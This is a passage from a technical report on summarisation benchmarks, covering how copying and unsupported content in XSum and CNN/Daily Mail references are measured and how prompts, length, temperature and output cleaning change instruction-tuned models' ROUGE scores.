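*SCURank* then used the nine models' summaries to train a small BART model already trained on CNN/Daily Mail. This did not fully remove its tendency to copy. Its density averaged 9.32 across the different ways of ranking the training summaries, more than three times that of the models it learned from. When the training summaries came mostly from one model, the average was 14.54. Ranking the summaries by ROUGE gave the highest density in both cases (16.34 and 18.46). Average coverage was about 0.95 in both cases, so coverage alone would not show this difference.

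This report has no comparable published figures for the models of late 2026 on these two datasets, but *Not too long do read* (2025), which studied very short summaries of scientific abstracts, gives some idea. In the summaries by Llama 4 and gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, 39–40% of words and about 81% of bigrams were new, close to the rates in XSum references. The same models would probably score lower on XSum, because a news article is much longer than an abstract and has more phrases to match. Still, newer models can clearly reword heavily when the task calls for it.

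Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on five datasets, from EU laws to web novels. (One dataset, CNNSum, is a collection of Chinese novels unrelated to CNN.) They measured variety of vocabulary, partly with the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number), but did not measure copying directly. Human summaries had more varied vocabulary on all five datasets, and the models followed the order of the source more closely.

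The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words start to repeat, and the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources. But the gap also appeared in a version of the ratio averaged over fixed-length windows (0.06 to 0.21 in favour of people), so length can't be the whole explanation. Current models may no longer copy long passages, but they still seem to follow the article's structure more closely than people do.

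### Attempts at a better measure

Several researchers have tried to replace the novelty rate. Bannihatti Kumar and Gangadharaiah (2022) proposed a metric for the degree of abstractiveness after finding that supposedly abstractive systems still copied a good deal. The 2026 proposal by Katwe and colleagues takes the share of a summary's words or bigrams that overlap with the article, c, and calculates two scores:

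- summary abstraction = 2SO/(S + O) × (1 − c)³, where S and O are the numbers of words in the summary and the article
- abstraction ratio = (1 − c)³ for the summary, divided by (1 − c)³ for the reference

Since 1 − c is the novelty rate, the abstraction ratio is the summary's novelty rate divided by the reference's, then cubed. A ratio of 1 means the summary rewords as much as the reference. Katwe and colleagues treat a bigram ratio above 2 as a high risk of unsupported content and a ratio between 1.2 and 2 as a moderate risk.

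The length term is meant to reflect that longer articles are harder to shorten, but it barely changes with article length. For a 20-word summary, it is 33 if the article has 100 words and 40 if it has 10,000. Cubing makes the score very sensitive when a summary is almost entirely copied. Reducing the overlap from 98% to 95% multiplies the score by about 16, as Katwe and colleagues themselves point out.

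The ratio also can't distinguish errors from paraphrases. Suppose the reference is "A historic library will shut in March over roof repairs", with a novel bigram rate of 8/9. A summary that wrongly changes "in March" to "in April" shares no bigrams with the article, so its ratio is 1/(8/9)³, or 1.42, a moderate risk. Changing "in March" to "this spring" also leaves no shared bigrams and gives the same ratio, although that summary is correct.

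Katwe and colleagues tested the scores on 50 articles from each dataset, although their abstract mentions 100 XSum documents. The four models were BART, a smaller version of it, Pegasus and a small multilingual model, all from around 2020. The ratio marked 22 of Pegasus's 50 CNN/Daily Mail summaries as high risk. This version of Pegasus was trained on XSum, so it would be expected to use more new words than the highlights do. The paper reports no human check of whether those 22 summaries contained more errors than the rest, so it is hard to say whether the ratio is useful even for choosing which summaries to check.

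A different approach is to have people judge what kind of rewriting took place. Zeweniuk, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Beyond Paraphrasing*, matched single facts in human summaries with the passages they came from and sorted them into three types, according to which text implies the other:

- In a paraphrase, the two say the same thing, so each implies the other.
- In a generalisation, they describe the same event but the summary leaves out detail. The passage implies the summary, but the summary does not imply the passage.
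- In a conclusion, the summary states something new that follows from the passage.

If a source passage describes investigators trying to work out what led to some deaths, saying that they "are working on a case" is a generalisation, while saying that "mystery surrounds" the deaths is a conclusion. The BBC's "child" for "young girl" would also be a generalisation. Generalisations and conclusions both introduce new words, so the novelty rate can't tell them apart.

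Zeweniuk and colleagues applied this to two news collections, DUC and MultiNews, and to FewSum, a set of business reviews. In the news summaries, 61–65% of the facts were paraphrases and 25–29% were generalisations or conclusions. The rest did not match any passage well enough to classify.

They then checked how many facts of each type appeared in summaries by GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, two small models from 2024. GPT-4o mini's summaries included 54% of the paraphrased facts, 34% of the generalisations and 31% of the conclusions, and Llama's figures were within about two points of these. The models could be worse at generalising, but they might also generalise in different places from the human writer or keep the original detail, and neither would count as a match. Zeweniuk and colleagues say they can't rule this out because they had no data linking the models' sentences to the source passages.

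## What the reference summaries say that the articles do not

The novelty rate can't show how far a reference summary goes beyond its article, so several groups of researchers have read the two side by side. They agree that most XSum references contain something that the dataset's version of the article doesn't support, and that this is less common in CNN/Daily Mail, but they disagree about whether to call it an error.

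### Two kinds of unsupported content

Maynez and colleagues call a passage of a summary unsupported if it neither paraphrases the article nor can be inferred from it. Unsupported content is intrinsic if it misuses material from the article and extrinsic if it comes from outside. In a summary of the ferry story, "Lifeboat crews cancelled all sailings until Friday" would be intrinsic, because the crews and the cancellation are both in the story but the operator cancelled the sailings. "The ferry ran aground in thick fog" would be extrinsic, because the story doesn't mention the weather.

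Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations in summaries by a BART model trained on XSum. One summary contained an intrinsic hallucination: it put a power station in Swansea, which the article mentioned only as the place a man came from. Another contained an extrinsic hallucination, giving a café the name Waverley, which was false and had no basis in the article. A third correctly placed its story in Cardiff, but this was also extrinsic because the location could not be worked out from the article.

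Intrinsic content can also be true. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them. A journalist who writes "President Obama" makes a connection that is correct but that the article doesn't support.

### Five summaries of 500 articles

Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from the XSum test split and collected five summaries of each. One was the reference, and the others came from four systems trained on XSum: the copying network of See and colleagues, the topic-based network of Narayan and colleagues, a Transformer trained from scratch, and a Transformer initialised with the parameters of the language model BERT. Three annotators, who had practised in two pilot rounds, compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article. They marked the words that the article did not support and labelled each marked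 passage as intrinsic or extrinsic.

The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word in common. The last column combines the faithful summaries with those that went beyond the article but were true.

| Summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Faithful or true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying network | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
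| Topic-based network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
| Transformer from scratch | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| Transformer started from BERT | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 34.7 |
| References | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not rated |

The reference summaries were about as likely as the machine summaries to contain unsupported content. The journalists who wrote them rarely misrepresented what was in the article, but their summaries had the highest rate of added information that the article did not support.

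These figures are conservative because a word counted only if all three annotators marked it. Maynez and colleagues later sent 1,869 of the 2,000 machine summaries (93%) for a second check because they contained marked words. The table's percentages give only about 1,530, so the larger number presumably includes summaries that only one or two annotators marked. The percentages also don't show how much of each summary is unsupported. The copying network had the lowest extrinsic rate, but its unsupported passages were longer, and the annotators marked 12,075 of its words as extrinsic, compared with 9,302 for the BERT-based system.

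In the second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to decide whether the marked machine summaries were true. They judged about 6% of the summaries with extrinsic content to be true, and Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of such content was false. The BERT-based system had the highest share judged true, about 10%.

This verdict applied to the whole summary, which makes individual additions look less accurate than they were. The GPT model that Maynez and colleagues dropped from the study correctly added that the London mayoral election was in 2016, but its sentence is false because it also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin".

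Cao and colleagues avoided this by labelling single names, places, dates and numbers. They found 2,838 of them in 800 BART summaries of XSum test articles. The articles supported 67.7%, while 15.5% were true additions, 14.8% were false additions and 1.9% were intrinsic errors. Slightly more than half of the additions were true, even though they counted an addition as false if they found nothing online to settle it. BART was also a stronger model than the four in the earlier study, so the way of counting probably explains only part of the gap.

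Neither study measured how many of the references' additions are false. Maynez and colleagues left the references out of the second round because they were "presumably factual", so the figure of over 90% applies only to machine summaries.

### Checking a summary against its article

Maynez and colleagues also tested whether a program could find the unfaithful summaries. They used an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their model was a version of BERT trained on pairs of single sentences, not on whole articles. They compared its scores with the annotators' judgements using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

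| Score | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment model | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Question answering | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The entailment model has an advantage over ROUGE and BERTScore because it uses the article, while they use only the reference. The method in the last row also uses the article. It generates questions from the summary and checks whether they have the same answers in the article. It failed here partly because a bad summary can produce easy questions. For example, one system wrote that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine", and the generated question was what type of mine had collapsed.

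Maynez and colleagues used an entailment score to choose among the four systems' summaries of each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% for the BERT-based system alone to 31.5%, but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9. Some of that fall was unavoidable, since the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores. An entailment score can't replace ROUGE, because a system could get a high score by copying any sentence from the article.

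### Sorting the pairs by hand

Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, asked how noisy the datasets are and also how hard. They took 200 pairs each from XSum, CNN/Daily Mail and Gigaword, a collection of news sentences with headlines. Two people labelled every pair separately, and the whole team then settled the disagreements. Each pair got the first label on this list that fitted:

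1. Incomplete or irrelevant: the reference breaks off or is unrelated to the article.
2. Entity missing: the reference has a name, date or event that is not in the article.
3. Evidence missing: the names are all there, but the reference depends on an idea that is not.
4. Extractive: the reference copies words from the article, mostly in order.
5. Paraphrase: most of the words are different or in a different order.
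6. Inference: writing the reference takes reasoning, or working out who or what an expression refers to.

| Label | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete, entity missing or evidence missing | 55% | 18% |
| Extractive | 0% | 18% |
| Paraphrase or inference | 45% | 64% |

Only two of the XSum references were incomplete, so nearly all of the 55% contained facts missing from the articles. The CNN/Daily Mail sample had no incomplete references, though the full dataset must contain some. Guo and colleagues show an article about a reality-television star's wedding plans whose entire reference summary is "Bachelorette spoiler alert".

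With 200 pairs per dataset, the margin of error is about ±7 percentage points for the 55% figure and ±5 for the 18% figure. None of the 200 XSum references was extractive, but up to about 1.5% of the full dataset, or more than 3,000 pairs, could still be. The categories are also hard to tell apart. Before discussion, the two labellers agreed on 73% of the XSum pairs and 68% of the CNN/Daily Mail pairs.

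Each pair could receive only one label, and noise came first on the list, so a reference with a missing name could not also count as a paraphrase. Tejaswin and colleagues write that most of the XSum pairs with missing entities would also have qualified as paraphrase or inference. The table therefore does not show that XSum needs less rewording than CNN/Daily Mail.

Their 55% is lower than the 77% that Maynez and colleagues found, the 70% that Suhara and Alikaniotis found and the 72% that Hasan and colleagues found. The gap is too large to be chance. It may arise because Maynez and colleagues' annotators marked any unsupported word, while the 55% counts only references with an entity or idea missing from the article. Still, in all four studies, more than half of the XSum references contained something that was not in the article.

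Tejaswin and colleagues also object that Bhandari and colleagues assumed in their human ratings that every fact in the reference is correct. In nearly a fifth of CNN/Daily Mail pairs, a faithful system would lose marks for leaving out information that is not in the article.

### How the fault reaches models and scores

Fine-tuning trains a summariser to predict the journalist's next word, even when that word is a first name that the article doesn't contain. The model can't learn to copy the name from the article, so it learns to add names that the article doesn't give.

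A summarisation model sometimes adds a correct detail that the article lacks. Cao and colleagues give the example of an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker", from which BART wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". To find where this knowledge came from, they trained one model on XSum and another on CNN/Daily Mail to fill in a missing name in a summary, given the article. Many of the true additions were probable under the XSum model and very improbable under the other. They then looked up the ten most similar training articles in each dataset. The names on which the two models differed most appeared 2.19 times on average in the XSum articles and 0.77 times in the CNN/Daily Mail ones. Much of the knowledge therefore seems to come from XSum's training split, which can contain other reports of the same events.

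ROUGE rewards the same habit. Its F1 score is 2k / (r + s), where k is the number of matching words and r and s are the lengths of the reference and the summary. Adding a word to the summary raises s by 1, and also raises k by 1 if the word matches. The expected score therefore rises whenever the chance of a match is greater than k / (r + s), which is half the current F1. For a summary that scores 40, typical of a good fine-tuned system on XSum, the threshold is 20%, so adding a name with only a 25% chance of being right raises the expected score.

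Instruction-tuned models haven't learned to imitate the references, but the references still affect their scores. *PrefixNLI* (2025) tested Llama 3 models on 2,500 test articles from each dataset. At each step, a small checker estimated whether the article supported the summary so far, and the method made words less likely if the checker rated them unsupported. With the largest model, the share of summary sentences that a separate checker classified as supported by the article rose from 81.5% to 87.0% on XSum and from 87.9% to 90.8% on CNN/Daily Mail.

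ROUGE-L on XSum fell by between 0.2 and 0.8 points for all three model sizes. On CNN/Daily Mail it rose by 0.9 points for the smallest model and barely changed for the other two. *PrefixNLI* attributes the difference to XSum's unfaithful references. The falls on XSum are small, and the smallest fall is hardly larger than the measurement error. Still, a developer who looked only at ROUGE on XSum would have rejected an improvement.

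### Attempts to clean the data

The GEM version of XSum keeps only about a tenth of the training pairs. Guo and colleagues point out that its developers never compared models trained on the filtered and original data, so the benefit of the filtering is unknown.

Guo and colleagues ran that comparison on their own cleaned versions of both datasets. They scored every training pair with three automatic checkers. The first measures how close the summary's words are in meaning to the article's, and the second measures how probable the summary is under a BART model given the article. The third, DAE, checks each grammatical link between words, such as who did what, against the article. They removed every pair that scored in the bottom 25% on any checker, which left 153,666 pairs of CNN/Daily Mail (54%) and 118,427 of XSum (58%).

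The filter removes a fixed share of pairs, however clean the dataset is. Tejaswin and colleagues counted missing facts in 18% of CNN/Daily Mail references, yet the filter discarded 46% of the pairs. It discarded 42% of the XSum pairs. If 77% of the XSum training references have unsupported content, as in Maynez and colleagues' sample, then at least 60% of the remaining pairs have it, even if every discarded pair did too.

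Guo and colleagues then trained the same BART model on the full data, on the cleaned data and on a random sample the same size as the cleaned data. They computed ROUGE-2 on a test split filtered in the same way as the cleaned data. The table also includes BLANC, which measures how much a summary helps a language model fill in blanked-out words of the article.

| Training data | DAE | BLANC | ROUGE-2 |
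| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSum, full | 0.420 | 0.0732 | 21.8 |
| XSum, random 58% | 0.413 | 0.0729 | 20.3 |
| XSum, cleaned 58% | 0.447 | 0.0738 | 21.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, full | 0.900 | 0.1593 | 23.8 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, random 54% | 0.905 | 0.1538 | 22.8 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, cleaned 54% | 0.907 | 0.1556 | 23.7 |

On XSum, cleaning the training data improved the DAE score and barely changed the other metrics. DAE was also one of the filters, so a model trained on pairs that DAE scores highly should do well on it. More usefully, a model trained on a little over half of the data did about as well as one trained on all of it. On CNN/Daily Mail the gains were even smaller, and the model trained on the full data did better on BLANC. Guo and colleagues did not use human raters, which they list as a limitation.

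Other researchers leave the data as it is and change the training. Loss truncation skips the examples whose references are least probable under the model, on the theory that these are noisy. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) found that it reduced unsupported names but left many, because noisy references are not always improbable. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) applied the idea to single words. On XSum, models learn the supported words early and keep assigning lower probability to unsupported ones, so the method ignores improbable words later in training.

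Cao and colleagues instead trained a classifier to recognise false names and penalised the summariser for them. As measured by that classifier, the share of correct names rose from 82.8% to 92.5%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 45.1 to 43.0. Loss truncation, when it dropped 70% of the data, lowered ROUGE slightly more and raised the share of correct names to only 84.1%.

All these methods are for people who train summarisers. Someone who tests a chat model uses only the test split, and its standard copies still contain the original references.

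### Whether a true addition is an error

Maynez and colleagues accept a summary that adds information not in the article if the information is true and makes the summary better, as do Cao and colleagues. For example, including Mr Juncker's title helps a reader who doesn't know who he is.

Most automatic checkers follow the stricter rule. They receive only the article and the summary, and count anything the article doesn't support as an error. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025), for example, prompts a model to answer "unfaithful" if the summary contains information "not present or implied by the document". *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of frontier models, still uses a test of this kind built from Maynez and colleagues' own labels.

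The strict rule is easier to apply, but even with it, it isn't always clear what the article supports. Guo and colleagues give an example from XL-Sum in which the article reports 10 job losses in Haverfordwest and 20 at a plant in Aspatria, Cumbria. According to the reference summary, 30 jobs are at risk at two First Milk creameries in Pembrokeshire and the Lake District. A reader can add up the total and may know that Haverfordwest is in Pembrokeshire, but the company's name doesn't appear in the text. Guo and colleagues class the whole summary as inconsistent.

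Telling true additions from false ones is much harder for a program. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, found Maynez and colleagues' labels unsuitable for testing this because, after they removed inconsistent examples, 92% of the rest were false. They built a balanced set of 1,336 summaries by attaching short descriptions to names, such as "a city of the United Kingdom" (true) or "a city in America" (false) for Belfast. Models had to classify each summary as faithful, containing true additions or containing false additions. GPT-4o scored 0.46 out of 1 on a measure where guessing gets 0.32, and 0.50 when it could look facts up. The main difficulty was recognising true additions. Newer models may do better.

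Liu and colleagues argue that the strict rule is unfair to human writers. In their account, people's additions are more often deliberate context, while models' are more often made up, so a checker that treats both as errors lowers the human score more. They tested this on their five datasets with four programs that split a summary into single claims and check each one. They ran the programs first with both the source and the web, then with the web search turned off. With both available, the human summaries scored higher than the models' on all five datasets.

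| Average share of claims supported by the source alone | Human | Five models | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese novels | 0.843 | 0.780 | +0.063 |
| Popular accounts of research papers | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |
| News stories from several sources | 0.816 | 0.751 | +0.065 |
| Scientific talks | 0.798 | 0.734 | +0.064 |
| EU laws | 0.850 | 0.787 | +0.063 |

The order changed only for the research papers, where a journalist writing for the public has to explain terms that the paper does not. This was also the only dataset where the prompt invited explanations, and the other four prompts told the models not to add anything. The argument holds where the task calls for background, but checking only against the source did not reverse the result elsewhere. Nobody in the study asked the writers why they added what they did, so the claim about their intentions is inferred from the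 scores.

The study included neither of the two news benchmarks, and XSum has a different problem. The BBC's story about the Essex crash mentioned the police car and the jogger, but only in its opening sentence, which the dataset removed. An annotator who sees only the remaining text is right to mark the jogger as unsupported, but this means the 77% figure reflects how the article-summary pairs were made. It can't show that journalists go beyond their stories more often than models do, and any comparison on XSum that finds models more faithful than people has the same flaw.

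Checking outside sources would confirm some of the details that the references add, such as an Olympic boxer's full name. It would help less with a local road accident, where the BBC page may be the only record, because Cao and colleagues' rule counts a true statement as false if nobody can confirm it.

Details that a model adds on XSum should be interpreted differently from those a journalist adds. The model never receives the article's opening sentence, so if its summary mentions the jogger, it has either guessed or seen the story during training. Restoring that sentence to the article before running the test avoids most of this problem. The article then automatically supports the reference, and any unsupported detail in the model's summary is one the BBC did not report.

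## How an instruction-tuned model is run on the two datasets

Unlike a fine-tuned summariser, an instruction-tuned model needs a request as well as the article. The tester decides what to ask for, how long the summary should be, how much randomness to allow and what to delete from the output before scoring. All of these choices affect the score.

The invented ferry story from the first section is short enough to follow through the whole process. Suppose it came from the BBC and the page opened with this sentence: "All 62 people on board a passenger ferry that ran aground off the coast of Norway have been brought ashore by lifeboat crews." XSum would remove that sentence from the article and use it as the reference summary. It has 23 words, the average length of an XSum reference summary.

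### Choosing the articles

For XSum, the tester first has to decide whether to give the model the article's opening sentence, which the dataset removes and uses as the reference summary. Restoring it is fairer to a chat model, but the model could then get a perfect ROUGE score by copying that sentence, so a run scored with ROUGE has to use the cut articles. Restoring the sentence makes sense when people or other models judge the summaries. For example, in *QuEst*, Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025) had a small chat model summarise XSum articles and two Llama models score the results without using the references.

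Few testers run a commercial model on a whole test set, partly because of the cost. Goyal and colleagues paid about $150 for roughly 2,600 GPT-3 summaries in 2022. At that rate, summarising all 11,490 CNN/Daily Mail test articles would have cost about $660 per model. Goyal and colleagues computed ROUGE on 500 test articles from each dataset, while Zhang and colleagues used 100 validation articles from each.

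Two larger studies appeared in 2025. *Unraveling the Capabilities of Language Models in News Summarization* (Odabaşı and Biricik) tested 20 models on 1,000 test articles from each dataset. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (Aly, Soliman and AbdelAziz) tested six open chat models on 2,000 CNN/Daily Mail test articles and left out XSum.

Content filters on commercial models can also shrink the sample. When OpenAI's or Google's filters for violence, sexual content, self-harm and hate speech blocked an article, Odabaşı and Biricik dropped it for every model. This left 938 of the 1,000 XSum articles but only 827 from CNN/Daily Mail. The 17% missing from CNN/Daily Mail probably includes a lot of crime reporting, so their scores on that dataset cover milder news than the full test set.

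### Writing the request

The prompt is usually the article followed by an instruction that sets the number of sentences. Goyal and colleagues wrote "Summarize the above article in N sentences", with N set to 3 for CNN/Daily Mail. For XSum they asked for one sentence and added the word "briefly". Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same instruction and ended the prompt with "Summary:", which shows a base model where to start writing.

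Odabaşı and Biricik used a longer prompt that gives the model the role of a news editor. The prompt instructs the model to read the article carefully, pick out the most important events and details, and then write a one-sentence summary without redundant information.

The effect of the request's wording varies greatly between models. Aly and colleagues tried five requests on CNN/Daily Mail, without worked examples. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores of two of their models.

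| Request | Llama 2 70B Chat | Mistral 7B Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A "concise and comprehensive" summary | 29.4 | 37.0 |
| An abstract, in a "direct and concise" summary | 35.3 | 37.4 |
| Up to three sentences | 37.1 | 37.4 |
| Up to two sentences | 37.8 | 36.8 |
| An extractive summary in two sentences | 38.2 | 36.1 |

Mistral leads by 7.6 points with the request in the top row, but Llama leads by 2.1 points with the one in the bottom row. A study that used only one of these requests would have reported a clear winner.

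Summary length is the likely reason. Llama's BERTScore precision rose from 86.0 to 87.9 between the top and bottom rows while its recall fell from 88.5 to 87.2, as one would expect if its summaries got shorter. The word "comprehensive" probably led Llama to write more, while Mistral's summaries seem to have stayed about the same length whatever the prompt requested.

One remedy is to report scores for several prompts. *Evaluating T0*, a worked example from the Allen Institute for AI, runs T0 on XSum with ten prompts, scores each one and then computes an overall ROUGE score. Picking the best prompt afterwards is less sound, because the choice then depends on the same articles that produce the final score. A tester who wants the best prompt should choose it on validation articles.

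### Keeping the length under control

Suppose a model reads the ferry story and answers, "Lifeboat crews rescued all 62 people from a passenger ferry that ran aground near Bergen." Of these 15 words, 11 are in the reference. The table also shows what happens if the model adds two more true sentences, "The operator blamed a faulty depth gauge. All sailings are cancelled until Friday." The last two variants instead add the opening line "Here is a short summary of the article", first alone and then as well as the closing line "Let me know if you would like more detail."

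| Text that the tester scores | Words | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sentence alone | 15 | 73.3 | 47.8 | 57.9 | 44.4 |
| With two more sentences | 28 | 42.9 | 52.2 | 47.1 | 32.7 |
| With the opening line | 23 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 36.4 |
| With the opening line and closing offer | 32 | 40.6 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 30.2 |

The two extra sentences add 13 words, of which only "the" matches the reference. Recall rises slightly, but precision falls by 30 points and the F1 score by almost 11. Nothing in the longer answer is wrong, and a reader might well prefer it.

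Sentence counts are easy to enforce but control length only loosely. The instruction-tuned GPT-3 that Goyal and colleagues tested wrote the requested number of sentences 98% of the time, but its sentences for CNN articles averaged 23.4 words, against 15.8 for BRIO, the fine-tuned summariser. Its three-sentence summaries were therefore longer than BRIO's, at about 68 words against 58, although BRIO wrote more sentences.

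Word limits worked worse with the same kind of model. Zhang and colleagues wanted summaries of about 50 words, to match those they had commissioned from freelance writers. GPT-3 consistently exceeded its word limits, so they asked for 25 words and got an average of 52. They gave the writers a word limit, though, because a sentence limit had produced summaries of very different lengths in a pilot.

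Newer models may follow word limits better, which a tester can check by counting the words in a few dozen answers before the full run. Any report of ROUGE scores should also give the average length of the summaries, since a reader can't otherwise tell whether a low score means the summaries were worse or just longer.

### Worked examples in the prompt

The examples in a few-shot prompt show the model how long a summary should be and how journalists phrase one. They also show it the faults in the reference summaries, which it cannot distinguish from the intended features.

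In the XSum pair about the road crash in Essex, the reference mentions a police car and a jogger that the cut article leaves out. Giving a model this pair as an example before the ferry story shows it that a good summary includes facts from outside the article, so it might then name the ferry company or the captain. Zhang and colleagues' raters found GPT-3's XSum summaries less faithful when its prompt included five examples. CNN/Daily Mail examples teach a model to write disconnected highlights.

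Odabaşı and Biricik tried to avoid this by choosing three examples by hand from the validation split and deleting misleading extra information from some of the reference summaries. They also picked the shortest articles they could, because some of the models could read only about 4,000 tokens at once. The examples were therefore cleaner and shorter than those the models were tested on.

Scores do not rise steadily with the number of examples in the prompt. Aly and colleagues gave their models one, three, five or seven examples. On CNN/Daily Mail, Llama 2 70B had a ROUGE-1 score of 38.3 with one example, 29.8 with three, 33.1 with five and 41.0 with seven, compared with 38.2 for its best zero-shot prompt. All three Llama models scored highest with seven examples. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B never beat their best zero-shot scores.

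The shape of this curve probably depends on which examples the models were given as well as how many. Seven average CNN/Daily Mail articles plus the one to be summarised would come to more than 6,000 tokens, and Llama 2's context window holds about 4,000, so the examples were presumably short or cut. The prompts also differed in the length they specified, which was "a few sentences" in the few-shot prompt and a number in most of the zero-shot prompts that scored well.

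### Temperature and cleaning

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and a higher temperature makes it pick less likely words more often. At a temperature near 0, it almost always picks the most likely word and gives nearly the same summary each time.

Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3. Odabaşı and Biricik left every model at its default temperature because, they argued, this is how people use them, although defaults differ between models. Aly and colleagues compared three temperatures on CNN/Daily Mail and chose 0.1.

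| Temperature | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 37.4 | 16.4 | 24.5 |
| 0.5 | 38.4 | 14.7 | 24.5 |
| 0.9 | 36.9 | 13.0 | 23.6 |

They conclude that 0.1 consistently gives the best ROUGE scores. On this dataset, that is clearly true only for ROUGE-2, which depends on exact word pairs and so falls most when a model chooses less predictable words. The setting affects scores less here than the wording of the request did for Llama.

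The tester then has to clean the answers, because chat models often add a greeting or an offer of further help. In the ferry example, the opening line lowers ROUGE-1 by only 1.4 points but ROUGE-2 by 8 points. The ROUGE-1 drop is small because "of" and "the" in that line happen to match the reference.

Several of the models Odabaşı and Biricik tested wrote a summary and then continued with code, new instructions or unrelated questions. Their program cut the text at known signs of this, such as a heading for new instructions or the marks that open a code block. They acknowledge that no list of patterns catches everything.

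A pattern can't safely remove an introduction that is part of the sentence. Goyal and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3 on a story about a board-game record. The earlier version's summary began "Four men completed a world record", and the later one's began "The article is about four men who have completed". The extra words lower precision, but deleting them would leave an incomplete sentence. It is better to ask the model in the prompt not to mention the article.

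Cleaning also hides faults that a user would see. After cleaning, a model that adds a page of irrelevant code to each summary may score the same as one that stops at the end of the summary. Two runs are therefore comparable only if their answers were cleaned by the same rules. A fair report would also include how many answers needed cleaning and how many were empty.

A chat model usually writes its three-sentence CNN/Daily Mail summary as one paragraph, so the tester should put each sentence on its own line, like the highlights in the reference, before computing ROUGE-L.

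### The benchmark of 20 models

Odabaşı and Biricik's study, published in January 2025, is the largest of these comparisons. It covers three commercial models and 17 open ones with at most about 11 billion parameters, all available by May 2024. Twelve of the open models appear from their names to be base models rather than instruction-tuned ones. The table shows ROUGE-L scores, multiplied by 100, for eight of the 20 models.

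| Model | CNN/Daily Mail, zero-shot | CNN/Daily Mail, three examples | XSum, zero-shot | XSum, three examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.9 | 23.4 | 22.0 | 24.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.8 | 23.8 | 19.3 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4 | 16.4 | 19.5 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Yi 9B | 21.1 | 18.0 | 25.3 | 26.2 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 15.3 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 17.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 17.6 |
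| Gemma 7B | 19.3 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0 | 5.2 | 12.8 | 2.3 |

Yi 9B, a small base model, has the highest ROUGE-L on both datasets when the prompt contains no examples. GPT-4 scores below the older GPT-3.5 Turbo throughout, which Odabaşı and Biricik attribute to GPT-4's more abstractive summaries.

They state in their abstract that worked examples did not improve the models' performance, and attribute this to the poor quality of the references. But with three examples, the ROUGE-L score rose for 8 of the 20 models on CNN/Daily Mail and 16 of the 20 on XSum, including all three commercial models on both datasets. A rise in ROUGE-L doesn't mean that the summaries got better, since a model learns from the examples to imitate the references that ROUGE compares its summaries with.

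The biggest drops in score came from models that often returned empty answers. With three examples in the prompt, Gemma 7B returned an empty answer for 580 of the 827 CNN/Daily Mail articles and 893 of the 938 XSum articles. If the empty answers scored zero, the 247 CNN/Daily Mail summaries it did write averaged about 18.7, close to its score of 19.3 without examples. Mistral 7B returned empty answers for 555 CNN/Daily Mail articles, and by the same calculation the rest averaged about 15.9, compared with 17.0 without examples. The scores fell mostly because these models failed to respond to a longer prompt, so faulty references can't explain much of the drop.

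On XSum, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 often wrote advice on how to summarise a news article instead of a summary. One possible cause is that chat models are trained on requests with markers around the user's turn, and without those markers they can continue the text rather than respond to it.

The instruction-tuned Mistral 7B best shows how much the set-up matters, because two studies tested the same version on the same dataset. When the prompt contained no examples, Aly and colleagues measured a ROUGE-L score between 23.5 and 24.5, depending on the request, while Odabaşı and Biricik measured 13.4 and found that the model tended to stop after a word or two. This gap of at least 10 points is larger than most differences between models in either study. The studies differed in their prompts, temperatures, articles and cleaning, and perhaps in their ROUGE software, so it isn't clear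 how much each difference contributed.

All 20 models are now well behind the best available. *BLooP* and *SCURank*, both from 2026, use these datasets for other purposes and don't rank current chat models.

### Standard set-ups

Shared evaluation software is meant to reduce this variation. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced one such system, HELM, which builds its XSum prompts from GEM's filtered copy. Its worked examples should therefore contain fewer unsupported facts than examples drawn at random from the original dataset.

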